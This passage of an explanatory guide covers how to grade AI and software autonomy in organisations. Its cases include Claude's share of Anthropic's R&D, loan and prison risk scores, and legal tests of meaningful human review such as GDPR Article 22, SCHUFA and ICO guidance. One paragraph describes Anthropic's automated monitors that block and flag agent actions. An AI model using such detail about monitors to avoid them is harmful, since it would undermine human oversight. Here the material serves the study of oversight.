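Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

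In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so collaboration (AL3) accounted for over 64%. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Modest rating errors would not erase a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. But an error that grew over time could exaggerate the rise, for example if staff began to describe Claude's part in their work more generously.

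Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had early outside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that report examined a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It concluded that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other people cannot easily check that conclusion either. A doubling in speed also neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%, since Claude could lead many tasks that hardly affect the pace.

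The index is hard to translate into a level of control. An AL4 task has a person supervising, but she might approve Claude's work before it takes effect or only read about it afterwards. If an engineer must accept a change to the company's software, the task is approved use. If Claude starts an experiment and the engineer looks at the results the next day, starting the experiment was unreviewed action. The 26% could include both, so it can't be read as the share of research that runs without review.

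Other counts from the same company give very different impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. People evidently still checked much of it, because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts hours instead. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

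Anthropic also counted individual decisions by its research and engineering agents, more than a billion of them in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor reviewed transcripts afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. These checks may well prevent harm, but a grader cannot count software as a human reviewer.

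A journalist could therefore accurately report that Claude produces most of Anthropic's code, that it leads a quarter of the company's research, or that it runs none of that research autonomously. A grader should find out what was counted before comparing such figures.

### What the system could do and what it may do

A level describes how people and software share a decision today. To judge how serious that arrangement is and how quickly it might change, a grader also needs to know what the system could do, what the organisation permits it to do, how far its actions reach, and whether anyone can undo them.

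Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that do less than they could. One is the group of agents that repairs gaps in data from sensors on drilling equipment. It could plan and carry out repairs by itself, but a person approves the consequential ones because a badly run repair can corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It could also carry out tasks (C3), but the company limits it to advice (A2).

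A grader who recorded only the second system's level would write "advisory use" and miss that the company could give it more authority without buying or building a more capable system. Zheng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an organisation can raise or lower an agent's permission without reassessing its abilities. An auditor should therefore ask who can make that change and whether anybody would tell her.

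A system's permissions can also exceed its capability. Zheng and colleagues recommend that capability limit permission, but a bank can still connect a simple scoring formula to its payment system and let it lend all night. A grader therefore has to record the authority the organisation actually gave the system, rather than infer it from capability.

A system's written permissions can also differ from its technical ones. The policy may require officers to approve every loan even though the software's login can release money without them. In that case, nothing prevents an unapproved payment except the software working as designed. The grader should therefore check both the policy and what the accounts allow.

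It helps to record in plain words what the system is permitted to do, because assessors can place the same approval queue at either the first or the fourth of Feng and colleagues' levels. They are much less likely to disagree about a statement such as "The software cannot send money until an officer accepts the offer."

### How far its actions reach

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates autonomy, how much a system does without human involvement, from agency, what it can perceive and affect. It divides agency into five levels. A system at the first level works only with the text that people give it, and one at the second can also use safe internal tools. A system at the third can read outside sources but change nothing. The fourth level allows changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft or a pending record, and the fifth allows changes that are hard to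 reverse, such as a payment or a final submission.

Two of their examples show why a grader should keep these separate. In one, an agent scans new legislation without supervision and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has a great deal of autonomy but cannot alter official records. In the other, an agent can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a person triggers the step. On the three-level scale, the first agent's posts count as unreviewed action, though a mistake in them does far less direct damage than a wrongly sent notice.

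Safin and Balta argue that the two properties should limit each other. When an agent does more without people, they have fewer chances to correct it, so it should be able to affect less. This is reasonable, but they support it with worked examples and a sketched diagram and have not measured how often errors occur in each arrangement. Graders can distinguish the two properties without accepting any particular trade-off between them.

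ARC has separate entries for the systems an agent can reach and the people it could affect. *System reach* ranges from a single internal system to other organisations' systems. *Blast radius*, the scale of potential harm, ranges from one user to the whole enterprise or the public. A loan agent might touch only one internal system and still affect every applicant.

For anything that spends money, the grader should record the total as well as the limit on each action. Software with a $500 limit per loan can still lend $5 million in a day by making 10,000 loans. A single record is not enough to determine how to add up exposure when several streams draw on the same money.

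ARC scores these and ten other features from 1 to 3, and any 3 puts the whole system in the highest risk tier. This stops an average from hiding a serious danger. A system that scores 1 on eleven features and 3 on reversibility averages about 1.2, which would look like low risk. But the rule may barely distinguish between a bank's systems. ARC gives a 3 to any system that handles regulated data, which would probably include credit files, so an advisory loan scorer would be in the same tier as software that lends without review. Keeping the facts separate, instead of combining them into one tier, avoids both problems.

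### Whether anyone can undo them

Reversibility is separate from approval, though the two are easy to confuse. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on the action and on how difficult or expensive it is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised it. A payment is no easier to recover because an officer signed for it, and a pending offer is easy to delete even if the software created it without asking anyone.

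Calling a decision "reversible" can also overstate how much of the harm can be undone. The bank can correct a wrongful refusal in its records the next morning, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. It can recover a mistaken payment only if somebody notices before the borrower spends the money. The record should therefore state who would notice a mistake, how long they would have and what the correction would cost.

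Zheng and colleagues limit the oil-field system to advice partly because an engineer cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. They expect a human reviewer to catch a flawed recommendation. But they also write that nobody can check the system's outputs against independent facts, and that judging them takes engineering experience. The protection therefore depends on whether the engineers can spot a plausible mistake, which the label "advisory" does not establish.

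### A record sheet

The sheet below covers one decision stream. The example is the invented bank's small-loan stream, with a limit of $20,000 for each loan.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision stream, from first step to final effect | Personal loans up to $20,000, from application to payment |
| What happens if nobody acts | The loan goes out |
| Level, and the scale it comes from | Unreviewed action (three-level scale) |
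| What the system could do | Could also price and issue larger loans; the bank has tested it only on small ones |
| What the policy permits | Lend up to $20,000 to applicants who pass the credit rules |
| What the accounts allow | Release any payment up to $50,000 |
| Reach | Customer files and the payment system; about 900 loans and $1.8 million on an ordinary day, with no daily limit |
| Undoing a mistake | Staff can recall a payment until the borrower withdraws it; they review a list of new loans each morning |
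| Evidence, and who supplied it | Payment logs that the grader examined; test results from the vendor |
| Date, and what would require a new grade | Date of the check; a new model, a higher limit or a change to the morning review |

In this example the accounts allow payments two and a half times as large as the policy does. The bank might never have noticed the gap if the grader had recorded only the level. A grader who cannot fill in a row should write "unknown" instead of copying the policy into it.

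## Grading advice by how far it changes decisions

The label "advisory use" doesn't tell an auditor how much the advice affects decisions. One loan officer may glance at the software's score after making up her mind, while another refuses everyone who scores below 600 without opening their files. Both cases count as advisory use, but the second officer has given the software authority over refusals.

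### Why agreement proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation. If a bank's loan officers agree with its software on 92% of loans, they may be following its recommendations, or most applications may be so easy that the officers would have made nearly all the same decisions without it.

People can also use advice to justify a decision they have already made. *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* (Feiner, 2024) reports on Sino Esthappan's research into how algorithms help decide who stays in jail. A judge who cites an algorithm's score when it suits her and ignores it otherwise will often agree with it, even if it never changes her rulings.

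A better measure is the change from the unaided decision. The bank runs the software on every application but hides the recommendation from officers for a random sample. Suppose the officers' decisions match 88% of the hidden recommendations and 92% of the visible ones. The advice then shifted about 4 decisions in 100. At a second bank, officers also match 92% of the visible recommendations but only 60% of the hidden ones, so the advice shifted about 32 decisions in 100, eight times as many.

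The same figures show how often people give way when they would otherwise have disagreed. If *U* is the match rate without advice and *A* is the match rate with it, the *switching rate* is

(*A* − *U*) / (1 − *U*).

This is 4/12, or a third, at the first bank and 32/40, or 80%, at the second. It is a net figure, since a few people may also move away from the advice.

A simpler method is to have each officer record a decision before she sees the score. But people who know a score is coming may put less effort into their first answer, which would make the advice seem more influential than it is.

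The other measure is the pass-through rate for advice, the *share of wrong advice that people follow*. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Officers at one bank follow 930 of the 950 good recommendations and 40 of the 50 bad ones. Officers at another follow all 950 good ones and 20 bad ones. Both groups follow the software's advice 97% of the time, but the first has a pass-through rate of 80% and the second has a rate of 40%.

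Officers would have made some of those mistakes without the advice. If officers who cannot see the advice make 10 of the same 50 mistakes, the advice can have caused at most the other 40. The switching rate on wrong advice is then (80 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 75%, at the first bank and 25% at the second.

This measure requires the bank to know which recommendations were wrong. A bank learns that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank can ask experts to re-examine a sample of cases, or insert deliberate errors into the recommendations, as it might when testing the reviewers of proposed actions.

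Even without an experiment, the override rate puts an upper limit on how many of the software's mistakes people corrected. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases and staff change only 1% of its recommendations, at least three quarters of the errors go uncorrected.

### Prison scores in Catalonia

Officials rarely depart from the scores produced by RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Staff assess each inmate about every six months and enter their answers into a fairly simple statistical formula that estimates several risks, including the risk of reoffending. The scores inform decisions about temporary leave and parole, but staff can change them and a judge can disregard them.

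Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan prison service, said that staff change the score in only 1% of cases, according to Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*. He gave a looser figure in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, saying that the score matches the validating staff's decision in at least 95% of cases. Both figures are one official's estimates, with no comparison group of staff who worked without the score, so Catalonia could resemble either of the two banks.

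Staff also supply the answers that produce the score. Some professionals who use RisCanvi admit to offsetting a high answer on one item with a lower answer on another, so that the total fits their own view of the inmate. They then have no reason to override the score, so an auditor who counted overrides would wrongly conclude that they had deferred to the tool.

A score can also keep its influence after staff have rejected it. In several reported cases, staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and justified the change, but prosecutors still cited the original score when opposing parole, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). An auditor should therefore follow the score through to the final decision and not stop at the first person who can change it.

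Dribia's 2024 audit, *Informe Tiresias*, reports that 72% of people who later reoffended violently had not received a high-risk rating from the full assessment. At the roughly 5% reoffending rate Dribia gives, about 50 of every 1,000 inmates would reoffend violently, and about 36 of them would not have a high rating. If staff overrode 10 of the 1,000 scores, they left at least 26 of those 36 unchanged.

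By this calculation, staff who change so few scores cannot be correcting many of the formula's misses, although the 1% figure is older than the audit. This does not mean that the staff were careless. Some of the 36 had a medium rating, which is itself a warning, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen what some of the others would do.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Experiments can provide the comparison that the Catalan figures lack. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real entries in a global health competition. The three conditions were working alone, seeing a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and seeing the recommendation with written reasons.

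*The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, Pan's blog post about human review of AI decisions, reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to reject an entry and 19 points more likely to side with the AI's recommendation. Written reasons raised the second figure by another 5 points. The 19 points measure the change from the unaided decision, so they are much better evidence of influence than any agreement rate.

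On subjective criteria, evaluators followed recommendations that came with reasons 12 points more often than those without, while on factual criteria there was no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's reasons were plausible text rather than an account of how it had reached its recommendation. An organisation that adds explanations to help people check the software may therefore find that they check it less.

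*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for a more direct test of wrong advice, a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into some of the other group's. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, and those who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

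The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with sound advice, a gap of 11.6 points. It reports a fall of 14 points, though, perhaps after a statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points.

AI-Rx attributes the fall to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to the AI. The trial had no group of doctors working alone, so it cannot show how they would have done without advice, and some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group. The trial shows that doctors who had training, and could ignore the AI, still did worse when its advice was bad.

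Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI advice, though not enough. Pan describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to under 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 45.5% among experienced ones.

### Judges who depart from the score

American judges have departed from risk scores more freely than prison staff in Catalonia appear to. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges who received risk scores for sentencing responded to them, but also departed from the associated recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other goals. For example, a judge may treat a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy even though young people are more likely to reoffend.

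In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so an auditor would have been right to grade the scores' influence higher in the first year than later.

Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Weak influence is not necessarily a success for human judgement, since the judges may have ignored useful information. The title of *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a paper about "judicial resistance" to a risk assessment tool, suggests that it is not rare for judges to push back.

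The difference from Catalonia may arise partly because judges have a recognised right to decide and are used to giving reasons, whereas prison psychologists work within a procedure centred on the score. The evidence does not settle this, because the Catalan figures count changes to a score and the American research measures changes in sentences.

### What turns advice into a decision

How a recommendation is built into people's work, especially what happens by default, can matter as much as its accuracy. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will strike again. Martínez Cristóbal explains that each risk level comes with set protective measures, such as patrols or regular visits, so an officer who leaves the level unchanged also decides how much protection the woman receives. An outside audit that Martínez Cristóbal cites found that officers changed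 only about 5% of the levels.

That 5% is also hard to interpret because officers can raise the level but not lower it. An officer who thinks the risk is overstated cannot record her disagreement. A grader should find out which changes a system allows before treating a low override rate as agreement.

Rankings and screening steps have a less visible effect, because they determine which cases people examine. At the Egyptian lender with the monthly list of overdue loans, staff may choose freely among the listed accounts and never think about the ones the software left off. In Catalonia, a ten-item RisCanvi screening helps decide which inmates receive the full 43-item assessment. Violent offenders go straight to the full version, and staff can request it for anyone else. But an inmate with a low screening score will usually get less scrutiny, so staff have fewer chances to discover that the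 score was wrong.

Wrongful rejections are particularly easy to miss in this kind of process. The evaluators in the competition experiment decided which entries went on to the next stage, so nobody at that stage would see the ones they rejected. If software hides low scorers, an auditor should pull a random sample of the hidden cases and have people assess them from scratch.

Workload also pushes people towards the recommendation. Martínez Cristóbal attributes the few changes in VioGén largely to overloaded police units, and partly to a rule that officers must write an extra report whenever they disagree with the system. Requiring officers to justify their decisions is reasonable, but requiring it only when they disagree makes disagreeing take more time than agreeing. A bank could avoid this by asking its officers for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agree with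 the system.

Fear of blame pushes officials in the same direction. Martínez Cristóbal finds it among Spanish officials too, but relies mainly on legal commentary, and a grader would want to see the effect in the decisions themselves. A grader could test for it by showing some officers only the score and others the same score with an explicit recommendation. Both groups would have the same information, so if the second group followed the score more closely, the recommendation would be influencing them for some other reason, perhaps because it protects them from blame.

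A warning can reduce reliance on bad advice. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received suggestions from a newer version of ChatGPT, with serious errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the doctors may simply have shifted some of their trust to those models.

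### When to stop grading it as advice

A grader can base her rule on whether the person's judgment or the software's recommendation usually prevails when the two would have differed. If the person's judgment does, the software is advising. If the software's recommendation does, even when it is wrong, the person is approving the software's decisions.

The grader should separate the cases that nobody sees from the rest. If the software filters out loan applicants before an officer looks at them, and they receive a refusal or no reply, it is acting on those applicants without review. It may still be advisory for the applicants the officer does see.

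For the cases that people do see, a reasonable rule is to stop grading the stream as advice when the switching rate on wrong advice is above one half. Of the two banks that agreed with 97% of recommendations, the one with a 75% switching rate would fail and the one with a 25% rate would pass. The grader should treat the failing stream as approved use with nominal approval and note that the policy still calls it advisory. The threshold is a judgement, but above it the software's mistakes prevail in most of the cases where people would otherwise have rejected them. European judges applied a related idea to credit scores in the SCHUFA judgment, which depends on how strongly a lender draws on the score.

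The test needs enough wrong recommendations to be informative. If officers follow 25 of 50 wrong recommendations, the true pass-through rate could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. A result near the threshold needs more cases, and a stream with only a handful of known errors should be marked "influence unknown" on its record sheet. RisCanvi falls in that category on the published evidence. The American sentencing scores, by contrast, look like advice, since judges seem to have departed from them for their own reasons.

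### Following good advice

A serious objection to this rule is that people who follow good advice are not surrendering their judgement, and a scale that marks them down could encourage them to disagree for show. Suppose a loan officer working alone makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 loans and the software makes 50. If she always follows the software, she makes 100 fewer mistakes. Likewise, the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model does well to sign proposals she has not checked.

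Some evidence supports this objection. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts, helps them decide consistently and tends to be more lenient than they are. In the competition experiment, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those working alone. Prison staff or evaluators who ignored such advice to prove their independence could do harm.

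The grade describes whether the officer or the software decides, and either can decide well. A bank may have sound reasons to let the software decide most small loans. An auditor still needs to know that it does, because the bank's protection then depends on the software staying accurate. If the software's error rate rose from 5% to 20%, the officer who always followed it would make 200 mistakes in 1,000 loans, more than she made on her own.

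People may not notice such a change. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained to be careful with AI and still did worse when half of their cases contained bad AI suggestions. Better software may make the problem worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, studied the effect of improving AI assistance. The HBS AI Institute concludes from it that the combined results of people and AI may not improve as much as the AI's accuracy does.

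An improved average can also hide mistakes about unusual cases. Lane and colleagues found that written reasons made evaluators more compliant without improving their decisions, and may have led them to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. Similarly, a lender whose overall losses fall could be turning down good borrowers who are unlike its past customers.

Better overall results are therefore a good reason to keep using the advice, but they don't show that it has little influence on decisions. A bank whose officers rightly follow the software nearly all the time can keep hiding the recommendation in a small random sample of cases to find out whether the officers, working alone, begin to do better than the software.

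## What the law counts as real human approval

A company can break data protection law by having a person click "confirm" on whatever its software decides. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out when human involvement is real, and a grader can borrow their tests even for decisions the law doesn't cover. The tests conflict in places, and most look at how a reviewer works, which is easier to check than whether she stops bad decisions.

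### The European rule on automated decisions

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

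Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company escape the rule with one click. European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 close this gap: if someone routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Their conditions for real involvement give a grader four things to check:

- The reviewer has the authority to change the decision.
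- She has the competence to change it.
- She considers all the relevant data.
- The organisation has recorded how far people take part in the decision, and at what stage.

In 2019 the British regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also suggested looking at reviewers' track records. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A grader needs to establish both conditions before applying that label, since agreement alone proves little.

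In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the authority found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions, which could cost drivers their income. Uber could have had people review the deactivations, but the authority held that a review must be able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still reduce the fine or reject the reasoning.

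### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions.

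In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument, which was in effect that its score was advisory. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

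The judges also considered the consequences of treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it. A company could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two firms.

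A grader can apply the ruling with three questions:

1. Does software turn personal data into a score or rating of someone?
2. Does another organisation use that score to decide whether to deal with the person?
3. Does a poor score lead to refusal in almost all cases?

If the answer to all three is yes, producing the score is already an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and only advice at a bank that does not.

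The third question has the same weakness as an agreement rate, though. Loan officers may refuse applicants with poor scores simply because the scores are right, so a grader would again have to see how the officers decide without the scores.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a new text, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to specify which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

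The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of its guidance on automated decision-making, gives five criteria. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
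- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because the designers finished their work before the system assessed any particular applicant. But the ICO doesn't regard every automatic step as a decision by the system. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, a person made that decision in advance. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software judges from someone's rental history and behaviour whether they may rent an expensive property.

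Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A British company may generally make solely automated decisions, with restrictions mainly on those that use sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, reach a human being and contest the result. Employers and lenders therefore have less reason to pretend that a person is deciding.

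The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who accepts everything without reading it still has that opportunity, so nominal approval meets the test. A grader who reads that "the law requires human involvement" should check which of these tests the writer means.

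The criteria are also not final. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that in November the ICO was still gathering evidence for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. For AI agents, it expects approval thresholds that match the risk of what the agent can do with personal data.

Other jurisdictions have different rules. In California, a grader should start from the definition of human involvement in the state's rules on automated decision-making technology. Under Australian rules that start on 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies some programs that only inform a decision. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that a program may be covered if it is a key factor in a person's decision. An employer would still have that duty even if its reviewer met all of the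 ICO's criteria.

### Two levels in one hiring process

The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use software that gives job applicants a suitability score, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand.

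The ICO saw evidence that when there were a lot of applications, managers concentrated on the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the lowest. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* illustrates this with a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she puts the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

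One hiring process can therefore contain two levels of AI integration. A manager weighs a successful candidate's score and answers, while the software in effect rejects another candidate for the same job. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding, which counts as meaningful involvement. It told employers either to review every candidate this way or to accept that they make automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

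These findings don't show how common the problem is, because thirty employers are a small group and the ICO says "many" without giving a number. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. But a grader who checked only how managers chose the interviewees would see careful work and miss the fully automated rejections.

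### Involvement that improves decisions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a more demanding standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The paper is not intended as legal interpretation, so failing its standard is not in itself a breach of the law.

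The EDPS borrows four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 academic paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- She is really able to override it when she should.
- Her intentions fit the role, so that she is trying to prevent harm.

Some of the paper's examples show why a formal right to override is not enough. Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, employees had the power to stop a wrong notice, but many processed notices without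 proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

The ICO's criteria do not include the condition about intentions. The EDPS supports that condition with an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer can therefore be competent, well informed and free to refuse, and still leave an unfair decision in place because it suits the bank.

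The EDPS also suggests that if people rely heavily on an advisory system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it operated on its own and supervise it accordingly.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so a grader should check whether they apply to the system yet. Article 14 is about whether people can oversee a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR is about whether anyone took a real part in a particular decision. Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, points out that a record of an override does not show what the oversight was like. In Phiri's example, a clinician overrules a confident AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital may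 be unable to show what she saw, which version of the model advised her or whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so the system has to record them then. These are practitioners' opinions, not rulings, but the advice is sound for anyone who expects an audit.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Evidence |
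|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Can change the decision | Required | All the relevant data | No rule | Record of how far and when people take part |
| CJEU (SCHUFA) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Poor scores almost always lead to refusal |
| ICO draft guidance | Can change the decision, with discretion | Training on the system's logic and limits | The data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum | Record of the reviewer's involvement |
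| EDPS | Can override without fear of the consequences | Training and subject knowledge | Enough to evaluate the output | "Sufficient" for the task; no minimum | Regular outside audits |

None of the tests sets a minimum review time, which is understandable because checking a photograph takes less time than checking a mortgage. But reviewers often lack time, so a grader has to work out separately how long reviewers have for each case.

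The SCHUFA row is nearly empty because the judges looked at what happened to applicants with poor scores and did not examine the bank's staff. A test based on outcomes is hard to satisfy with paperwork, but it gives a bank little guidance beyond following the score less closely.

### One hiring round under every test

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for a job. An outside company's tool analyses the written answers and marks 60 applicants green, 140 amber and 400 red. One recruiter has two working days, or 900 minutes, to choose whom to interview. She spends ten minutes on each green applicant and two minutes on each amber one, which leaves 20 minutes for the red ones, or three seconds each. She has had training, can open every answer and CV, may interview anyone, and must click before any applicant is rejected.

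| Test | Green (60) | Amber (140) | Red (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Human decision | Depends on what she considers | Solely automated |
| SCHUFA reasoning | Score is probably not the decision | Unclear | Score is itself the decision |
| ICO draft guidance | Meaningful involvement | Depends on what she considers | Solely automated |
| Intelligence services' test, if it applied | Human decision | Human decision | Human decision |
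| EDPS | Unknown until somebody measures it | Unknown until somebody measures it | Not meaningful |
| Australian disclosure rules | Probably disclose | Probably disclose | Probably disclose |

Most of the tests give the same result for the red applicants. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the outside company may also have made those 400 decisions, in which case it would owe the applicants an explanation. The judgment was about credit scores, so a court might not extend it to hiring.

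The amber applicants are the hardest to classify. Two minutes could be enough for the recruiter to read a short answer and notice that the tool had misjudged it, but she could also spend them looking for a reason to agree with the tool. The grader could check which files she opened, how long she kept them open and how many amber applicants she treated differently than their scores suggested.

Reading a random 40 of the red applications would not change the ICO's verdict on the other 360, but it would still be worth doing because it might reveal that the tool rejects good candidates. Giving every applicant ten minutes would take 100 hours, more than six times what the recruiter has. Employers who can't do this could tell red applicants that software rejected them and offer a human review to anyone who asks.

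The legal verdict also can't replace the grade. The law puts the red rejections in the same category as rejections that software sends by itself, but on the three-level scale they are approved use with nominal approval, since nothing happens until the recruiter clicks. The grader should record both the verdict and the grade, because the recruiter still has the right to refuse.

### A reviewer who passes and catches nothing

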